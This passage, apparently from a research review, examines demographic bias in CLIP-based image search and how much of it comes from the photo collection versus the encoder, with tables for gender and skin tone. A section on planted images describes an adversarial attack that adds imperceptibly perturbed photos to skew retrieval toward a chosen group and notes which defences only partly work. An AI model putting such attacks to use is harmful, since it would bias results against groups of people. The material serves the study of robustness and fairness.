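An image search can give unfair results because of its encoder or because of the photos it searches. Lazzaro and colleagues separated these two causes by running the same models on collections with different mixes of people. For gender, they used collections of 3,000 COCO photos, with men in 30%, 50% or 70% of the photos. Half the queries described photos of men and half photos of women.

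They tested CLIP, BLIP-2 and two debiased versions of CLIP, FairCLIP and CLIP-DEB. CLIP-DEB estimates the biased parts of the image and text embeddings, aligns them with each other and removes them. The gaps below are the difference, in points, between queries about women and queries about men in how often the top five results showed the gender in the target photo. Every gap favoured queries about women when men made up 30% of the collection, and queries about men when men made up 70%.

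| Model | Right photo in top five, even mix | Gap, even mix | Gap, 30% men | Gap, 70% men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.9% | 3.7 | 23.6 | 15.1 |
| CLIP-DEB | 51.5% | 10.6 | 31.6 | 11.6 |
| FairCLIP | 45.1% | 0.9 | 17.3 | 17.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 81.4% | 2.0 | 17.1 | 11.6 |

If a model ignored gender completely, its results would mirror the collection, so a 30/70 mix would produce a gap of 40 points. CLIP's gaps were 23.6 points in favour of women and 15.1 in favour of men. Their midpoint favours women by about 4 points, close to the 3.7 measured with an even mix, and each gap is about 19 points from that midpoint. As a rough estimate, then, the uneven collection contributes about 19 points and the model about 4. For CLIP-DEB, the same calculation gives about 22 points from the collection and 10 from the model. Its debiasing seems to have overcorrected in favour of women.

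FairCLIP's gap with an even mix was close to zero, but its accuracy was 8 points lower than CLIP's. The race version did worse, putting the right photo first for only 18.0% of queries, compared with 41.4% for CLIP, and matching the person's skin tone much more often for darker-skinned people. Lazzaro and colleagues didn't test a CLIP model fine-tuned the same way but without the fairness term, so ordinary fine-tuning may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

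Debiasing the encoder therefore leaves most of the bias when the image collection is uneven. The collection's effect was even larger for skin tone, with gaps of 27.6 and 33.9 points for CLIP. Captions rarely mention skin tone, so the model has little basis for ranking either group higher and mostly returns images of the group that is more common in the collection.

Which gender appears disadvantaged can depend on the measure. When 70% of the people in the collection were men, the results showed women less often than men, but CLIP found the exact photo among its top five results 11.3 points more often for queries about women. This was partly because there were fewer similar photos of women to confuse with the right one.

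### Planted images

Anyone who can add photos to a searchable collection could deliberately skew its results. Lazzaro and colleagues showed that a few planted photos with imperceptible changes could tilt results towards a chosen gender or skin tone while still fitting the query. Debiased versions of CLIP offered little protection. At the larger perturbation limit, the attack almost always succeeded against both them and the original. This makes sense, because debiasing removes naturally occurring associations but doesn't prepare the model for images altered to exploit its encoder.

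The attacker in these tests had full access to the encoder, which is realistic for public models such as CLIP but not for private models. BLIP-2 resisted much better when it used a separate scoring step that the attacker hadn't accounted for. As with the test-time defences for classification, an attacker who knew about that step might do better.

JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, helped only partly. At the strongest setting, the planted photo still came first in 44% to 64% of searches, and accuracy did not fully recover. On the gender queries, CLIP put the right photo first 17.5% of the time, compared with 29.2% without an attack. These attacks weren't designed to survive compression, so the results probably overstate how well it works as a defence.

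### Are some groups easier to attack?

Equal accuracy on ordinary images doesn't guarantee equal accuracy under attack. Suppose a model labels 90% of people correctly in each of two groups, but the correct label's similarity score usually leads the next-best label's by 0.06 for the first group and 0.03 for the second. An attack that reduces that lead by 0.04 would leave most answers about the first group unchanged but flip most answers about the second.

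Direct measurements of this for vision-language models are very scarce. The closest are Lazzaro and colleagues' results for a weaker version of their attack, which didn't always succeed. The table shows the gap between groups in how often the right photo came first, in points, with an even mix of people in the collection:

| Model | Skin tone, no attack | Skin tone, attacked | Gender, no attack | Gender, attacked |
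|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, transformer encoder | 10.1 ± 4.7 | 16.5 ± 3.7 | 1.6 ± 1.4 | 0.2 ± 0.9 |
| CLIP, convolutional encoder | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 13.3 ± 1.9 | 4.9 ± 1.8 | 3.8 ± 1.1 |
| CLIP-DEB | 8.5 ± 5.0 | 14.9 ± 2.9 | 3.8 ± 0.9 | 2.7 ± 2.5 |
| FairCLIP | 1.1 ± 1.1 | 2.9 ± 2.8 | 2.3 ± 2.0 | 1.1 ± 0.8 |

Under attack, the skin-tone gap in the first three models grew by 6 to 8 points, always to the disadvantage of darker-skinned people. For CLIP with a transformer encoder, average accuracy fell from 41.4% to 25.8%. Since each group supplied half the queries, accuracy must have fallen from about 46% to 34% for lighter-skinned people, a loss of about a quarter of their correct results, and from about 36% to 18% for darker-skinned people, a loss of about half. FairCLIP's gap stayed small, but its accuracy under attack was only 9.7%.

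The increase for the transformer encoder is not much larger than the variation between repeated samples. The convolutional encoder gives clearer evidence, and the agreement among the three models adds support, though all three derive from CLIP and were tested on the same photos. The gender gaps didn't grow under attack. The stronger version of the attack reduced accuracy to almost zero for everyone, so the gaps disappeared.

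The attacker here added a competing photo and left the right one unaltered, so this isn't quite robust accuracy in the usual sense. A test closer to the standard one would perturb photos of different groups and count the errors. *PRSM* (2025) does something similar for text, without an attacker, by measuring how CLIP's search results change when the query is reworded. Rewording changed the full ranking considerably and the top results less, with small but consistent differences between queries about men and women.

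There also appear to be no tests of whether adversarial training widens the gaps between groups in vision-language models. Studies of TeCoA, FARE and similar encoders report averages over whole datasets rather than results for each group. One reason for concern is that these encoders lost far more accuracy on naturally difficult photos than on typical ones. If photos of some groups are more often dim, cluttered or unlike the training data, adversarial training could reduce accuracy more for those groups. It could also narrow the gap under attack by protecting the people whose results are now easiest to change.
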